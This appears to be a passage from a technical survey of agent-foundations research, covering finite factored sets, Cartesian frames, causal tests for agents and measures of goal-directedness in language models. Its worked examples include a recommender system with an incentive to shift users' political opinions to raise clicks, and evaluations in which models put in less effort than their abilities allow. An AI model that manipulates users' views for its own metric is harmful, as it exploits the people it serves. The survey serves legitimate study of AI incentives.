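Inference runs in the other direction, from orthogonality data to time order. The input is a set of observable worlds and a database with one list of triples (A, B, C) in which A is orthogonal to B given C and another of triples in which it isn't. An order such as "X before Y" can be inferred if it holds in every factored set that fits the database, including those with hidden structure.

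Garrabrant left open whether a program can always determine if a proposed order follows from a database. A program can search ever larger factored sets for a counterexample, meaning one that fits the database but violates the order. Finding one shows that the order doesn't follow, but if none has been found, one might still exist among larger sets. The question is therefore at least limit computable, since the program can answer "it follows" until it finds a counterexample and then change its answer once. Making it computable in the strict sense would require an upper limit on the size of the sets to search. Mayer wrote in a forum comment that he was writing up a proof that the finite problem is decidable, and that he would probably work on efficient inference next. If that proof has been published, it is hard to find.

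Limiting the size of the hidden set would not by itself make the search practical. For four observable worlds and a hidden set of 16 elements, there are five ways to arrange the factors, up to relabelling, and 4^16 ways to assign hidden elements to observable worlds, which gives about 2 × 10^10 candidates. With 24 hidden elements, there are about 2 × 10^15. One could also search for proofs like the one for the two-bit example, but Garrabrant considers it unclear whether that can be made efficient.

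Filling in the database is also a problem, because each entry involves three partitions of the set of observable worlds. The number of partitions of a set is its Bell number, so the number of triples is the cube of the Bell number.

| Observable worlds | Binary variables that produce them | Partitions | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 15 | 3,375 |
| 8 | 3 | 4,140 | 7 × 10^10 |
| 16 | 4 | 10,480,142,147 | 10^30 |

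At a billion independence tests per second, testing takes just over a minute for eight worlds and more than 30 trillion years for sixteen. Sixteen worlds correspond to four binary variables, for which PC needs at most 24 tests. There are six pairs of variables, and each pair can be tested conditional on four subsets of the other two.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to factored sets, because nobody has to fill in the whole database. The two-bit example uses two of the 3,375 entries. But somebody has to decide which entries to test, and if a person does that by picking promising variables, much of the advantage over causal graphs is lost. The theory lacks a method for finding the few informative partitions without trying them all.

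Garrabrant also suggests inferring the order directly from the probabilities, without a database. Five binary factors behind 16 observable worlds have only five adjustable probabilities, while an arbitrary distribution over those worlds has 15. The distributions that the factors can produce therefore form a thin surface in the space of all distributions, and its shape carries information about the structure. This approach might work even when no two variables are independent, which he expects to be usual when a large hidden structure lies behind a few observable worlds. He doesn't give an algorithm.

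Standard causal discovery software works at a much larger scale. *Differentiable Structure Learning and Causal Discovery for General Binary Data* (2025) cites a 2017 paper in which researchers applied a program called fast greedy equivalence search to brain scans. According to the 2017 paper's title, the program can handle "a million variables and more." A million binary variables have 2^1,000,000 possible worlds, a number with about 300,000 digits. The software never lists them because it works with variables, which somebody has already chosen, and the links between them. The resulting graph may still be wrong. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* advises treating graphs from such methods as candidate hypotheses, since the assumptions behind them may fail.

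### From toy examples to neural networks

The worked examples are small. *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples*, a blog post, translates the collider, the chain and the fork into factored sets by hand. In the collider, two binary causes determine an effect by "exclusive or", except that the effect is always 0 when a six-sided die lands on 6. This gives 24 worlds. The effect's history contains both causes and the die, so both causes come before the effect, and the causes stop being orthogonal once the effect is known. In the fork, the two effects share a factor, but neither comes before the other. These results agree with the causal graphs. The post infers nothing from data, and it notes that the order comes out right because the factored set was built that way.

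More ambitious proposals would use an inference algorithm to learn about objects from video, or to identify concepts inside a language model. Factored sets are attractive for this because nobody knows in advance which variables a network uses, and many candidates are functions of one another. But the proposals depend on efficient inference, which Mayer had not started working on when he discussed them. Twenty yes-or-no features of a network's activity have about a million combinations, and a set that large has far too many partitions to consider each one. No public software for inferring factored sets from data, and no learning algorithm from 2025 or 2026, is easy to find.

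The mathematics has progressed further than the software. Real activations are continuous, so modeling them requires infinite factored sets, where Garrabrant's original definition of history can fail. Another paper from 2024 defines a history that can differ between outcomes, and proves that two variables' histories are disjoint exactly when the variables' independence follows from the independence of the underlying sources. Mayer wants an infinite theory because the world is probably infinite in some respects, and we would like a guarantee that enough data will bring the inferred structure close to the true one.

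A small test on a neural network would be possible without a general algorithm. An experimenter could generate prompts from a few independent random choices, such as a name, a colour and a number, and record some yes-or-no features of the network's activity. Changing one choice at a time would reveal each feature's true history. The experimenter could then hide the choices, look for pairs of features that show the two-bit pattern, and check whether the inferred order matches the order given by the true histories. The order of the network's layers would be the wrong comparison, because a later layer can remove noise that an earlier one contained. The cleaned-up feature then has the shorter history and comes "before" the noisy one, although the network computes it afterwards.

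## Cartesian frames and the boundary between agent and world

A factored set describes a world without specifying which part of it is the agent. The two-room model assumes one division between agent and world, but one could equally count the robot's wheels as part of the agent, or treat two robots as a single team. Cartesian frames describe many such divisions of the same world and how they relate. Garrabrant presented the theory in twelve posts, starting with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020). He developed it from his work with Demski on embedded agency, aiming to derive an agent's inputs, its outputs and the order of its decisions instead of assuming them.

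### The umbrella matrix

A person may or may not carry an umbrella, and the day may be rainy or sunny. There are four possible worlds: UR (umbrella, rain), US (umbrella, sun), NR (no umbrella, rain) and NS (no umbrella, sun). A person who can look outside before leaving has four policies.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | UR | US |
| Never carry it | NR | NS |
| Carry it only in rain | UR | NS |
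| Carry it only in sun | NR | US |

A Cartesian frame is a matrix in which each row is a way the agent can be, each column is a way the environment can be, and each entry is the world that results. In symbols, a frame is C = (A, E, ·), where A is the set of rows, E is the set of columns and a · e is the world in row a and column e. The matrix contains no probabilities or rewards, because the theory is about what an agent could do, not what it will or should do.

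A fact is a set of worlds. For example, "the person carries an umbrella" is the set {UR, US}. For any fact S, Garrabrant defines:

```
ensure S     some row lies entirely inside S
prevent S    some row lies entirely outside S
control S    the agent can both ensure S and prevent S
observe S    for any two rows a₀ and a₁, there is a row a that equals a₀ in every
             column where a's own world is in S, and equals a₁ in every other column
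```

The person controls whether they carry an umbrella, because the "always" row lies inside {UR, US} and the "never" row lies outside it. They also control whether their umbrella matches the weather, using the two conditional rows. These two facts and their negations are the only ones they control. They can prevent getting wet, which happens only in NR, but they can't ensure getting wet because the day might be sunny.

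An agent observes a fact if it can make any choice depend on that fact. For example, the row "only in rain" matches "always" in rain and "never" in sun. Every other pair of rows can be combined in the same way, so the person observes rain. If we remove the two conditional rows, no row contains both UR and NS, and the person no longer observes rain. They also lose control over whether the umbrella matches the weather, but they still control whether they carry it.

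Rohin Shah, who reviewed the theory in the *Alignment Newsletter*, notes that the criterion for observing a fact is all-or-nothing, since removing a single conditional row, or policy, makes the fact unobservable. The criterion can also be too generous, because a bystander with only one row observes every fact. Any conditional policy built from that row is the row itself, which the bystander already has. So the definition captures whether anything prevents an agent's choices from depending on a fact, not whether the agent has information about it.

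### Why an agent can't observe what it controls

Garrabrant proves that no agent both controls and observes the same fact, provided that the frame has at least one column. Suppose a person both controls and observes whether they carry an umbrella. In the rain column, the "always" row has an umbrella and the "never" row doesn't. Observation requires a row that matches "never" wherever the person carries an umbrella and "always" wherever they don't. If that row has an umbrella in the rain column, it must match "never" there, which has none. If it has no umbrella there, it must match "always", which has one. Both cases are contradictions, so no such row exists. The same argument works for any fact and any column.

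The theorem suggests that the facts an agent observes come earlier in time than the facts it controls. In *Time in Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant develops this idea with an example in which two players write a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe picks the second and Yosef picks the third. Yosef's frame has eight rows because he has two options for the first digit and four for the third: write 0, write 1, copy Zoe's digit or reverse it. In this frame he doesn't observe Zoe's digit, because his choice of the first digit can't depend on it.

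Garrabrant represents Yosef after his first move by transferring the first digit to the environment, an operation called externalising. The new frame has four columns, one for each possible pair of first digits, and 16 rows, one for each way of making the third digit depend on that pair. Yosef now observes Zoe's digit but no longer controls his own first digit. Garrabrant proves that, in general, an agent never gains control of a fact or loses an observation as its earlier choices move into the environment.

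The matrix can therefore grow as the agent's power shrinks. Yosef has fewer decisions left after his first move, but twice as many rows, because each row must now specify what he would do after each of the two possible first digits.

### Morphisms, equivalence and subagents

A morphism is a way for one frame's agent to play another frame's game. It consists of two functions. One, g, sends each row of the first frame to a row of the second. The other, h, runs backwards and sends each column of the second frame to a column of the first. The two routes to a world must agree:

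```
C = (A, E, ·)     D = (B, F, ⋆)

a · h(f)  =  g(a) ⋆ f     for every row a of C and every column f of D
```

Let C be the umbrella frame with only the "always" and "never" rows, and D the one with all four. Sending each row and column to the one with the same name is a morphism from C to D. There is no morphism from D to C. It would have to send rain to rain and sun to sun, because matched entries must be the same world, including its weather, and then the row "only in rain" would have no counterpart in C.

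Many of the theory's ideas are statements about morphisms. One example uses a frame whose agent has only one option, so the frame has a single row, which lists all the worlds in S, one per column. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020) shows that a morphism from this frame to a second frame picks out a row of the second that lies entirely inside S, so the second frame's agent can ensure S exactly when such a morphism exists.

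Two frames are equivalent if deleting duplicate rows and columns from each leaves the same matrix, up to relabelling. This makes the theory sensitive to how much detail the worlds contain. If we record only whether the person gets wet, "always" and "only in rain" become the same row, as do "never" and "only in sun". The resulting two-row agent controls nothing, and it observes only facts that are true in every possible world or in none.

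Adding detail to the worlds can also remove observations. Suppose the worlds record which policy the person follows, as well as the umbrella and the weather. Each row then consists of worlds that appear in no other row, so no row can match one policy in rain and another in sun. The person therefore no longer observes rain, even though their behaviour hasn't changed. Garrabrant has a similar example in which an agent observes whether a number is prime only if the worlds leave out the temperature. This is a serious problem for reading an agent's observations from a complete physical description, which would include the state of its brain or hardware.

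*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents subagents as the theory's most intriguing feature. An additive subagent faces the same environment with fewer options. For example, a person who commits to ignoring the weather keeps only the "always" and "never" rows, and is an additive subagent of the person with all four rows.

A multiplicative subagent is like one member of a team. We can split the four-row person into one part that decides what to do in rain and another that decides what to do in sun. To the rain part, the sun part's decision belongs to the environment:

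| | Rain | Sun, and the sun part carries it | Sun, and the sun part doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it in rain | UR | US | NS |
| Don't carry it in rain | NR | US | NS |

The rain part has no influence on sunny days. Its full matrix has four columns, because the sun part has made its decision whether or not it rains, but the two rain columns are identical and merge into one.

In general, C is a subagent of D if, for every column e of C, some morphism from C to D sends a column of D to e. Garrabrant and colleagues make this definition easier to interpret by proving a decomposition theorem, which states that every subagent is a multiplicative subagent of an additive subagent. The larger agent commits to choosing from some of its options, and the subagent is a member of the team that then makes the choice. They hope to use this to study how the interests of a group, such as a company with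 several departments, relate to those of its members.

The members' separate frames don't always determine the team's frame. In Shah's example, Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the world records only whether somebody pressed it. In each person's frame, the environment may also press the button, so we can't tell from these frames whether a third person could press it too. If the world also recorded who pressed the button, we could tell.

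Mathematicians already knew these matrices as Chu spaces, and Garrabrant renamed them to mark his interpretation. *The logic of quantum mechanics* (2025) uses the same matrices but replaces the agent's options with physical states and the environments with "effects", which are roughly the possible results of measurements. Its morphisms satisfy the same condition. The mathematics therefore doesn't depend on one side of the matrix being an agent. In the umbrella example, swapping the rows and columns gives a frame in which the weather is the agent and controls whether it rains.

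### From quick checks to an exponential search

Checking whether an agent controls a fact takes about |A| × |E| steps, because a program reads each entry once. Checking directly whether the agent can observe the fact takes about |A|³ × |E| steps, because for each ordered pair of rows, the program tries every row as their combination and compares it column by column.

A faster check for observation follows from one of the equivalent definitions in *Cartesian Frames Definitions*. An agent observes rain if its frame is equivalent to one that combines one agent for rainy days with another for sunny days. A program can first confirm that the agent's choice never affects whether it rains, then count the distinct rows within the rain columns, within the sun columns, and overall. The agent observes rain if the product of the first two counts equals the third. The check passes with all four policies,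 since 2 × 2 = 4, but fails without the conditional ones because only two distinct rows remain overall. It takes about as long as reading the matrix, plus some sorting.

The table compares these computational requirements for the umbrella frame and for a frame with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. For morphisms, which relate two frames, it assumes both frames are the same size.

| Question | Steps or candidates | Umbrella frame | 1,000 × 1,000 frame |
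|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent control a fact? | \|A\| × \|E\| | 8 | 10^6 |
| Does it observe a fact? (direct check) | \|A\|³ × \|E\| | 128 | 10^12 |
| Does it observe a fact? (counting rows) | about \|A\| × \|E\| | about 8 | about 10^6 |
| Is there a morphism? (all pairs of functions) | \|B\|^\|A\| × \|E\|^\|F\| | 1,024 | 10^6,000 |
| Is there a morphism? (column functions only) | \|E\|^\|F\| | 4 | 10^3,000 |

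The last line uses a shortcut. Once we choose a column mapping, each row of C determines which worlds its matching row in D must contain, so a program can search for matches one row at a time. But the number of possible column mappings is still exponential.

Garrabrant asked whether deciding if a morphism exists is NP-complete, though he added that the question didn't seem that important. It is NP-complete, at least if the number of possible worlds can grow with the size of the frames, but a published answer is hard to find. Checking a proposed morphism is quick, so the problem is in NP. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, we can translate the satisfiability problem into it. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause in a list true, where a clause is a statement such as "p or q or not r".

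The first frame has two columns for each variable, such as "p true" and "p false". The second has one column for each variable. Both frames have a row that contains only the variables' names, which forces a morphism to send the column p to either "p true" or "p false". The backward function h therefore assigns each variable a truth value. In the first frame, each clause also has a row that shows the truth values of its variables and a blank elsewhere. In the second frame, each clause has one row for every combination of values that makes it true, which is seven rows for a clause with three variables. We label the entries with their clause, so rows for different clauses can't match. A clause's row in the first frame then has a matching row in the second exactly when the assignment makes the clause true, and a morphism exists exactly when some assignment makes all the clauses true.

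This is a worst-case result, and some morphisms are easy to find. A single pass through the matrix finds those that show an agent can ensure a fact.

### A matrix too large to write down

For most real systems, nobody can write down the matrix that these checks require. A device that reads ten binary signals once and then takes one of two actions has 2^10, or 1,024, possible readings. A deterministic policy assigns an action to each reading, so the matrix has 2^1,024 rows, or about 1.8 × 10^308, one for each policy. A computer can store any single policy in 1,024 bits, but it can't list them all.

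A compact description can sometimes replace the matrix. If the device can follow any policy, and the worlds record only the signals and the action, then the device observes its signals by definition and no calculation is needed. The matrix becomes informative when some rows are missing because the device can't follow those policies. But then someone has to know which policies those are, and for a complicated system this is usually what one wants to find out.

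Frames also require a known set of possible worlds to describe the agent's situation. A robot that must choose a room before it finishes calculating where the charger will be can't list those worlds correctly, because some worlds it considers possible contradict the result of the calculation. Garrabrant calls extending frames to this kind of uncertainty a major open problem.

### The formalisation in HOL

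DeepMind published a formalisation of Cartesian frames in HOL, a theorem prover for higher-order logic, covering definitions and results from Garrabrant's posts. Readers had noticed a few errors in the posts, including a wrong symbol in a proof and an incorrect list of the facts that one example agent could prevent. A formalisation is good at catching such errors, though it tests only the proofs.

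Category theory treats all the frames over a given set of worlds as one collection, which is hard to represent in HOL because it is too large to be a set. If any set could serve as a frame's rows, any set of frames could too, and each would give a different frame. There would then be at least as many frames as sets of frames. If the frames formed a set, this would contradict Cantor's theorem, which says that a set always has more subsets than members. Restricting the theory to finite frames avoids the problem, and Garrabrant thought that little would be lost, since he had mostly imagined finite cases.

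There is also a very basic Chu space example for Avalog, an experimental theorem prover. A later formalisation, or software that analyses the frames of actual systems, is hard to find. Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) distinguishes a boundary, which divides the objects in the world into inside and outside, from a frame, which divides the world's possible states into two independent parts. Every boundary can be recast as a frame, but not every frame can be recast as a boundary. Garrabrant still considered frames the more basic idea, but he had moved on to factored sets, which he cared more about developing than Cartesian frames.

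### Looking for agents in a neural network

Shah likes the theory as a way to think about agency, and credits it with the first nice formalisation of a long-running AI safety discussion about where to draw the line around an agent. But he warns readers not to expect a result about "how to look at a neural net and find agents within it". A frame describes the point of view of something we have already decided to treat as making choices. It assumes that the agent can choose freely among its rows, so the theory can't be applied directly to deterministic physical laws.

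A trained network with fixed weights and no randomness follows one policy, so its frame has a single row. Like the bystander, it controls nothing and observes everything. To get a more interesting frame, we have to decide what counts as something the network could have done. The alternatives might be the policies it would follow under other instructions, or the policies it would follow if training had produced other weights. Shah suggests the second reading, in which the network "chooses" its parameters. The two readings give different frames for the same network, and the theory has no rule for preferring one.

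*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the properties philosophers have proposed as essential to agency depend on a frame of reference, and concludes that any basic science of agency must allow for this. If that is right, the question "Is there an agent in this network?" is incomplete until someone specifies a frame, and an experimenter would still need to know which frames are worth specifying.

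One could fill in a small frame by experiment. The rows might be 20 instructions to a language model, the columns ten test situations, and the entries broad outcomes, such as whether the model sent an email. Running each combination ten times would take 2,000 runs. To test whether the model observes that a message comes from its user, the experimenter would take pairs of instructions and look for a third that makes the model follow one of them when the message comes from the user and the other when it doesn't. Failing to find a third could mean that the model can't tell the difference, or only that the 20 instructions didn't include the right one.

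The results would also be noisy, which the present theory can't handle. Garrabrant shows this by adding a third column to the umbrella frame, for a meteor that strikes before the person is born. Every row now contains the meteor world, M. A fact that includes M can't be prevented, and a fact that excludes M can't be ensured, so the person controls nothing. One failure in 2,000 runs could likewise leave a language model with no control under this definition. We can restore control by assuming there is no meteor, which deletes the column, but an experimenter who deletes inconvenient columns can make almost any agent look powerful. A better definition would require the agent to succeed with some stated probability. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding probabilities over environments as future work.

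Even a clean experiment of this kind would measure the model without testing the theory. The theorems hold for every matrix, so an unexpected matrix could only show that the experimenter was wrong about the model. To make a testable prediction, Cartesian frames would need a rule that selects a frame for a given system using data an experimenter can collect. The selected frame would then have to predict something new, such as which outcomes the system can still bring about after a change in its surroundings, and do so better than frames that draw the boundary elsewhere.

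## Causal tests for agents and for goal-directed behaviour

A Cartesian frame describes a system's options only after someone has decided that the system makes choices. Two lines of work, both involving researchers at DeepMind, try to replace that decision with evidence. One tests whether a system acts differently when researchers change the effects of its actions. The other measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal.

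### Diagrams with decisions in them

Both tests use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with three types of variable. Decisions are what an agent chooses, utilities are what it tries to increase, and chance variables are everything else. An arrow into a decision represents information the agent has when it decides. The diagram gives probabilities for everything except the decisions, and a policy gives the probabilities for those. In an example from *Agent Incentives* (2021), a recommender system decides whether to show a user political posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the posts and opinions both affect the number of clicks, which is the system's utility. The arrows show that the system could get more clicks by changing the user's opinions.

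Influence diagrams date from the 1980s. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) relates them to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting a system. A plain causal graph can represent the physical stance, which predicts a system from how it works, while an influence diagram can represent the intentional stance, which predicts it from its goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

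PyCID, an open-source Python library, can calculate an agent's incentives from a diagram that the user has drawn. For diagrams with several agents, it can also find stable combinations of policies, as *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) demonstrates. The examples in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), such as a job-market game, are small. A published limit on diagram size is hard to find, but the number of possible policies gives a rough idea. A single yes-or-no decision that depends on six yes-or-no observations has 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, deterministic policies, so a program that lists every policy can fail on a diagram with fewer than ten variables.

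### Agents adapt when their actions have different effects

Somebody still has to choose which variables to treat as decisions. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose to settle this by experiment. Roughly, they define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

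Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves as intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30, so a sensible mouse goes right. But a clockwork mouse that always goes right would produce the same data.

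To tell them apart, Kenton and colleagues use a mechanised causal graph, which pairs each ordinary variable with a second variable for the rule that sets it. The mouse's choice gets a decision rule, its position gets a slipping rule, and whether it finds the cheese gets a rule for where the cheese is. A change to a rule applies to every trial, so the mouse has time to learn about it, but setting an ordinary variable affects only one trial, after the learning is over.

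The procedure then has three steps:

1. Find the arrows. For each pair of variables, the experimenter fixes all the others, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. If the cheese is now on the right only 10% of the time, the real mouse learns to go left, so an arrow runs from the cheese rule to the decision rule. The mouse also switches if it starts slipping 75% of the time, so another arrow runs from the slipping rule to the decision rule.
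2. Separate ends from means. The experimenter puts the cheese on either side with equal probability, so the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of finding the cheese. The mouse then stops responding to changes in slipping, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means. Finding the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is nothing to cut off in its case. Finally, the experimenter makes the mouse slip half the time, so its choice no longer affects its position. It stops responding to where the cheese is, which confirms that it was adapting because of the consequences. Kenton and colleagues call the arrow from the cheese rule "terminal".
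3. Label the variables. A terminal arrow runs from the rule for a utility to the rule for a decision. The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, finding the cheese is a utility and its position is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

With the clockwork mouse, no arrow from another rule reaches the decision rule, so the procedure finds no agent.

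### The number of experiments

The mouse's graph has six variables, counting the rules. If each has two settings, the first step takes up to 192 experiments, because each variable is observed under all 32 combinations of settings for the other five. A model with ten ordinary variables and a rule for each takes about ten million experiments, and one with twenty takes about 2 × 10^13. Each experiment also needs enough trials to estimate probabilities. Kenton and colleagues note that other causal discovery methods can be more efficient but usually require further assumptions.

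Fewer experiments require new learning. In the mouse example, two slipping rules and two cheese rules give four combinations, plus the settings that cut off effects. Ten ordinary variables, one of them a decision, give 2^9, or 512, combinations. Retraining 512 times is feasible for a small game-playing program but not for a large language model.

Whether retraining is necessary depends on what counts as the system. An installed thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater started to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues also count the process that trains a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. A language model with fixed weights is a less clear case, because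 it may adapt to a change that the experimenter describes in the prompt.

### What the experimenter has to supply

The proof that the procedure labels everything correctly assumes that the experimenter can impose any deterministic rule on any variable and that every agent responds optimally to each change. It also assumes that each agent breaks ties consistently, because otherwise an agent might switch between equally good actions for no reason. If two agents, such as a robot and the person it assists, share a utility, the procedure merges them into one.

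The strongest assumption is that someone has already chosen suitable variables. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as a utility, and if they leave out the mouse's choice, it labels the position as a decision. Kenton and colleagues accept that decisions and utilities are relative to a frame, which is close to what Abel and colleagues argue about agency in general. So the procedure can correct a diagram of a system we already understand fairly well, but it can't search an unfamiliar neural network for agents.

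Kenton and colleagues apply it to worked examples rather than collected data. In one, a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor follows the critic's advice. Working through the steps shows that both are agents, and together they try to influence their surroundings. A plausible diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to do so. In another example, a recommender maximises predicted clicks instead of real ones, which is meant to remove its incentive to change users' opinions. But if its model of users comes from past clicks, a change in how opinions respond to posts changes the predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy.

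### Goals as predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how goal-directed a system is instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Following Dennett, the paper treats a system as goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has a goal helps predict its behaviour.

To turn a goal into a prediction, they take each level of success an agent could have and find the most random policy that achieves it. Such a policy assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and how well it pursues it. For a single decision, these policies have a simple form:

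```
m(a)  =  exp( β · u(a) )  /  Σ exp( β · u(b) ),   over all available actions b

MEG   =  the highest average, for any β, of   log₂ m(a)  −  log₂( 1 / number of actions )
```

Here u(a) is the expected utility of action a, and m(a) is the predicted probability of that action. The number β sets how reliably the predicted agent chooses well, from 0 for random choice to infinity for perfect choice. The average is over the actions the real agent takes. With several decisions, the scores are added together and u includes the value of what comes later.

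Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which is always better by the same amount, and picks the better one 90% of the time. The most accurate m also gives the better action a probability of 0.9. The score is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits per decision. An agent that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always picks the better action scores 1. An agent that picks the worse action 90% of the time also scores 0.53, because its behaviour is equally predictable from the goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such agents a negative score instead.

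The score changes if the stakes vary. Suppose the better action is worth three times as much in half of the decisions as in the other half, but the agent still picks it 90% of the time in each half. The goal predicts fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so no single β fits both halves, and the score falls to about 0.45 bits.

### Forty squares and a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right. It gets 10 points for each step on the goal square, −10 for each step on a cliff square along the top row and −1 for each step anywhere else. Wind pushes it an extra square upwards 30% of the time. The team measured how well this known goal predicted each policy, and also trained a small neural network to find the assignment of values to squares that best predicted the policy.

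The table gives totals over a whole run in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Policy | Score for the known goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
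| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random moves | 0.008 | 0.091 |

A larger goal region is easier to reach, so reaching it is generally weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. But the score for the best goal found stays high, because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicts that policy well.

When an agent makes only 10% of its moves at random, its MEG score for the known goal is far below that of an optimal policy. This is probably because mistakes matter more beside the cliff, and the agent moves randomly as often there as elsewhere. MEG can therefore give a low score to an agent that pursues its goal competently but doesn't make fewer mistakes where they matter more.

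For a known goal, the calculation has a single best β, and a standard method finds it by working backwards through the task and adjusting β in small steps. The experiments ran on a laptop, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features, and MacDermott and colleagues expect large problems may be intractable. The calculation also requires the ability to run other policies in the environment, so recorded behaviour alone is not enough.

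Goal-directedness is harder to measure when the goal is unknown, because the search can miss the goal that best explains the behaviour. In the first row of the table, the search averaged 34.3, but the best goal should score at least 37.8 because the known goal is itself an assignment of values to squares. The result is therefore a lower bound on goal-directedness, and a low score may only mean that the search failed or that the test left out the variable the agent's goal depends on. One theorem helps with distant goals. If an agent's choices affect next week only through tomorrow's state, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's.

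### Does any behaviour fit some goal?

A familiar objection to measuring goal-directedness is that any behaviour is optimal for some goal, if only the goal of behaving in exactly that way. MacDermott and colleagues agree that the measure is trivial if goals can refer to the agent's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. For example, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. They therefore define goals over variables that exclude the actions, such as the squares of a grid, and mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative.

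The restriction does exclude some behaviour. Suppose a robot always moves clockwise around four squares, numbered 1 to 4, and is equally likely to start on any of them. From square 1 it moves to 2 rather than 4, but from square 3 it moves to 4 rather than 2. No values for the squares explain both choices, so its score is 0 even though its behaviour is regular. If we allow the goal of making clockwise moves, its score is the maximum of one bit per move. The reply works, but the result depends heavily on the variables an experimenter chooses.

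In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from such cases that goal-directedness can't be an objective property. It is hard to say whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and each of these goals may give a different score. They also object that the diagrams represent the agent as if it were alone. When two mice compete for the cheese, each has to reason about the other, and the computation needed to solve the problem grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

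MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this, since they describe MEG as the evidence that a given set of variables provides about goal-directedness. A relative measure can still be useful. If the goal of reaching one square predicts a robot's moves and the goal of reaching another doesn't, that is a fact about the robot. But the prediction may fail in new situations, because MEG covers only the conditions in which the agent was observed. A goal that merely coincided with the true one there could score equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG under interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, but leave this to future work.

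### Language models that measure once

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) made an early attempt to measure goal-directedness in language models. They treated a policy as goal-directed if it looked more like the result of optimising a randomly chosen reward than like random choice, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart in decision problems with ten states. To imitate rare and frequent rewards, they then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on either one token of each text or every token. A classifier could distinguish the resulting models by their internal activity. This is weak evidence about goals, because the classifier may have detected only the training method.

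Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that MEG confuses willingness with ability. A weak model may fail at a task while doing its best, and they want to count it as fully goal-directed. They therefore compare a model's result with what its own abilities would allow:

```
goal-directedness  =  (actual result − random result)  /  (best result its abilities allow − random result)
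```

In one task from Everitt and colleagues, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure each one any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. With five blocks to choose from, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm and a tower of the tallest two averages 17.5 cm. To estimate the height a model's abilities allow, the researchers test its measuring separately, then run 10,000 simulations of an agent that makes the same errors but always picks the two blocks with the highest estimated heights. The score is the model's gain over random choice divided by the gain its abilities allow. If a model's measuring skill would allow 17.3 cm but it builds only 16.4 cm, its score is 1.4/2.3, or about 0.61.

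The other tasks were to divide blocks of known height into two nearly equal towers, to build those towers despite distractions and random interference, and to do all of this without knowing the heights. The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task for each of three, four and five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Most models fell short, often because they measured too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

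Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. Longer prompts don't fully explain the gap either, because the Gemini models generally did better when the team led them through the same steps within one conversation. The models' ranking was similar across the four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something stable about each model.

The method assumes that a model tries hard on the small tasks that measure its abilities. If it doesn't, the test underestimates its abilities and overestimates its goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues also excluded runs that a model didn't finish within a set number of steps, usually about 100, which may have favoured the smaller models. Their formula uses a random baseline, as MEG does, but it doesn't predict individual actions, which is MEG's central idea, and the test doesn't check whether a model adapts when the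 effects of its actions change. It measures effort towards the goal in the prompt and can't detect a goal that nobody specified.
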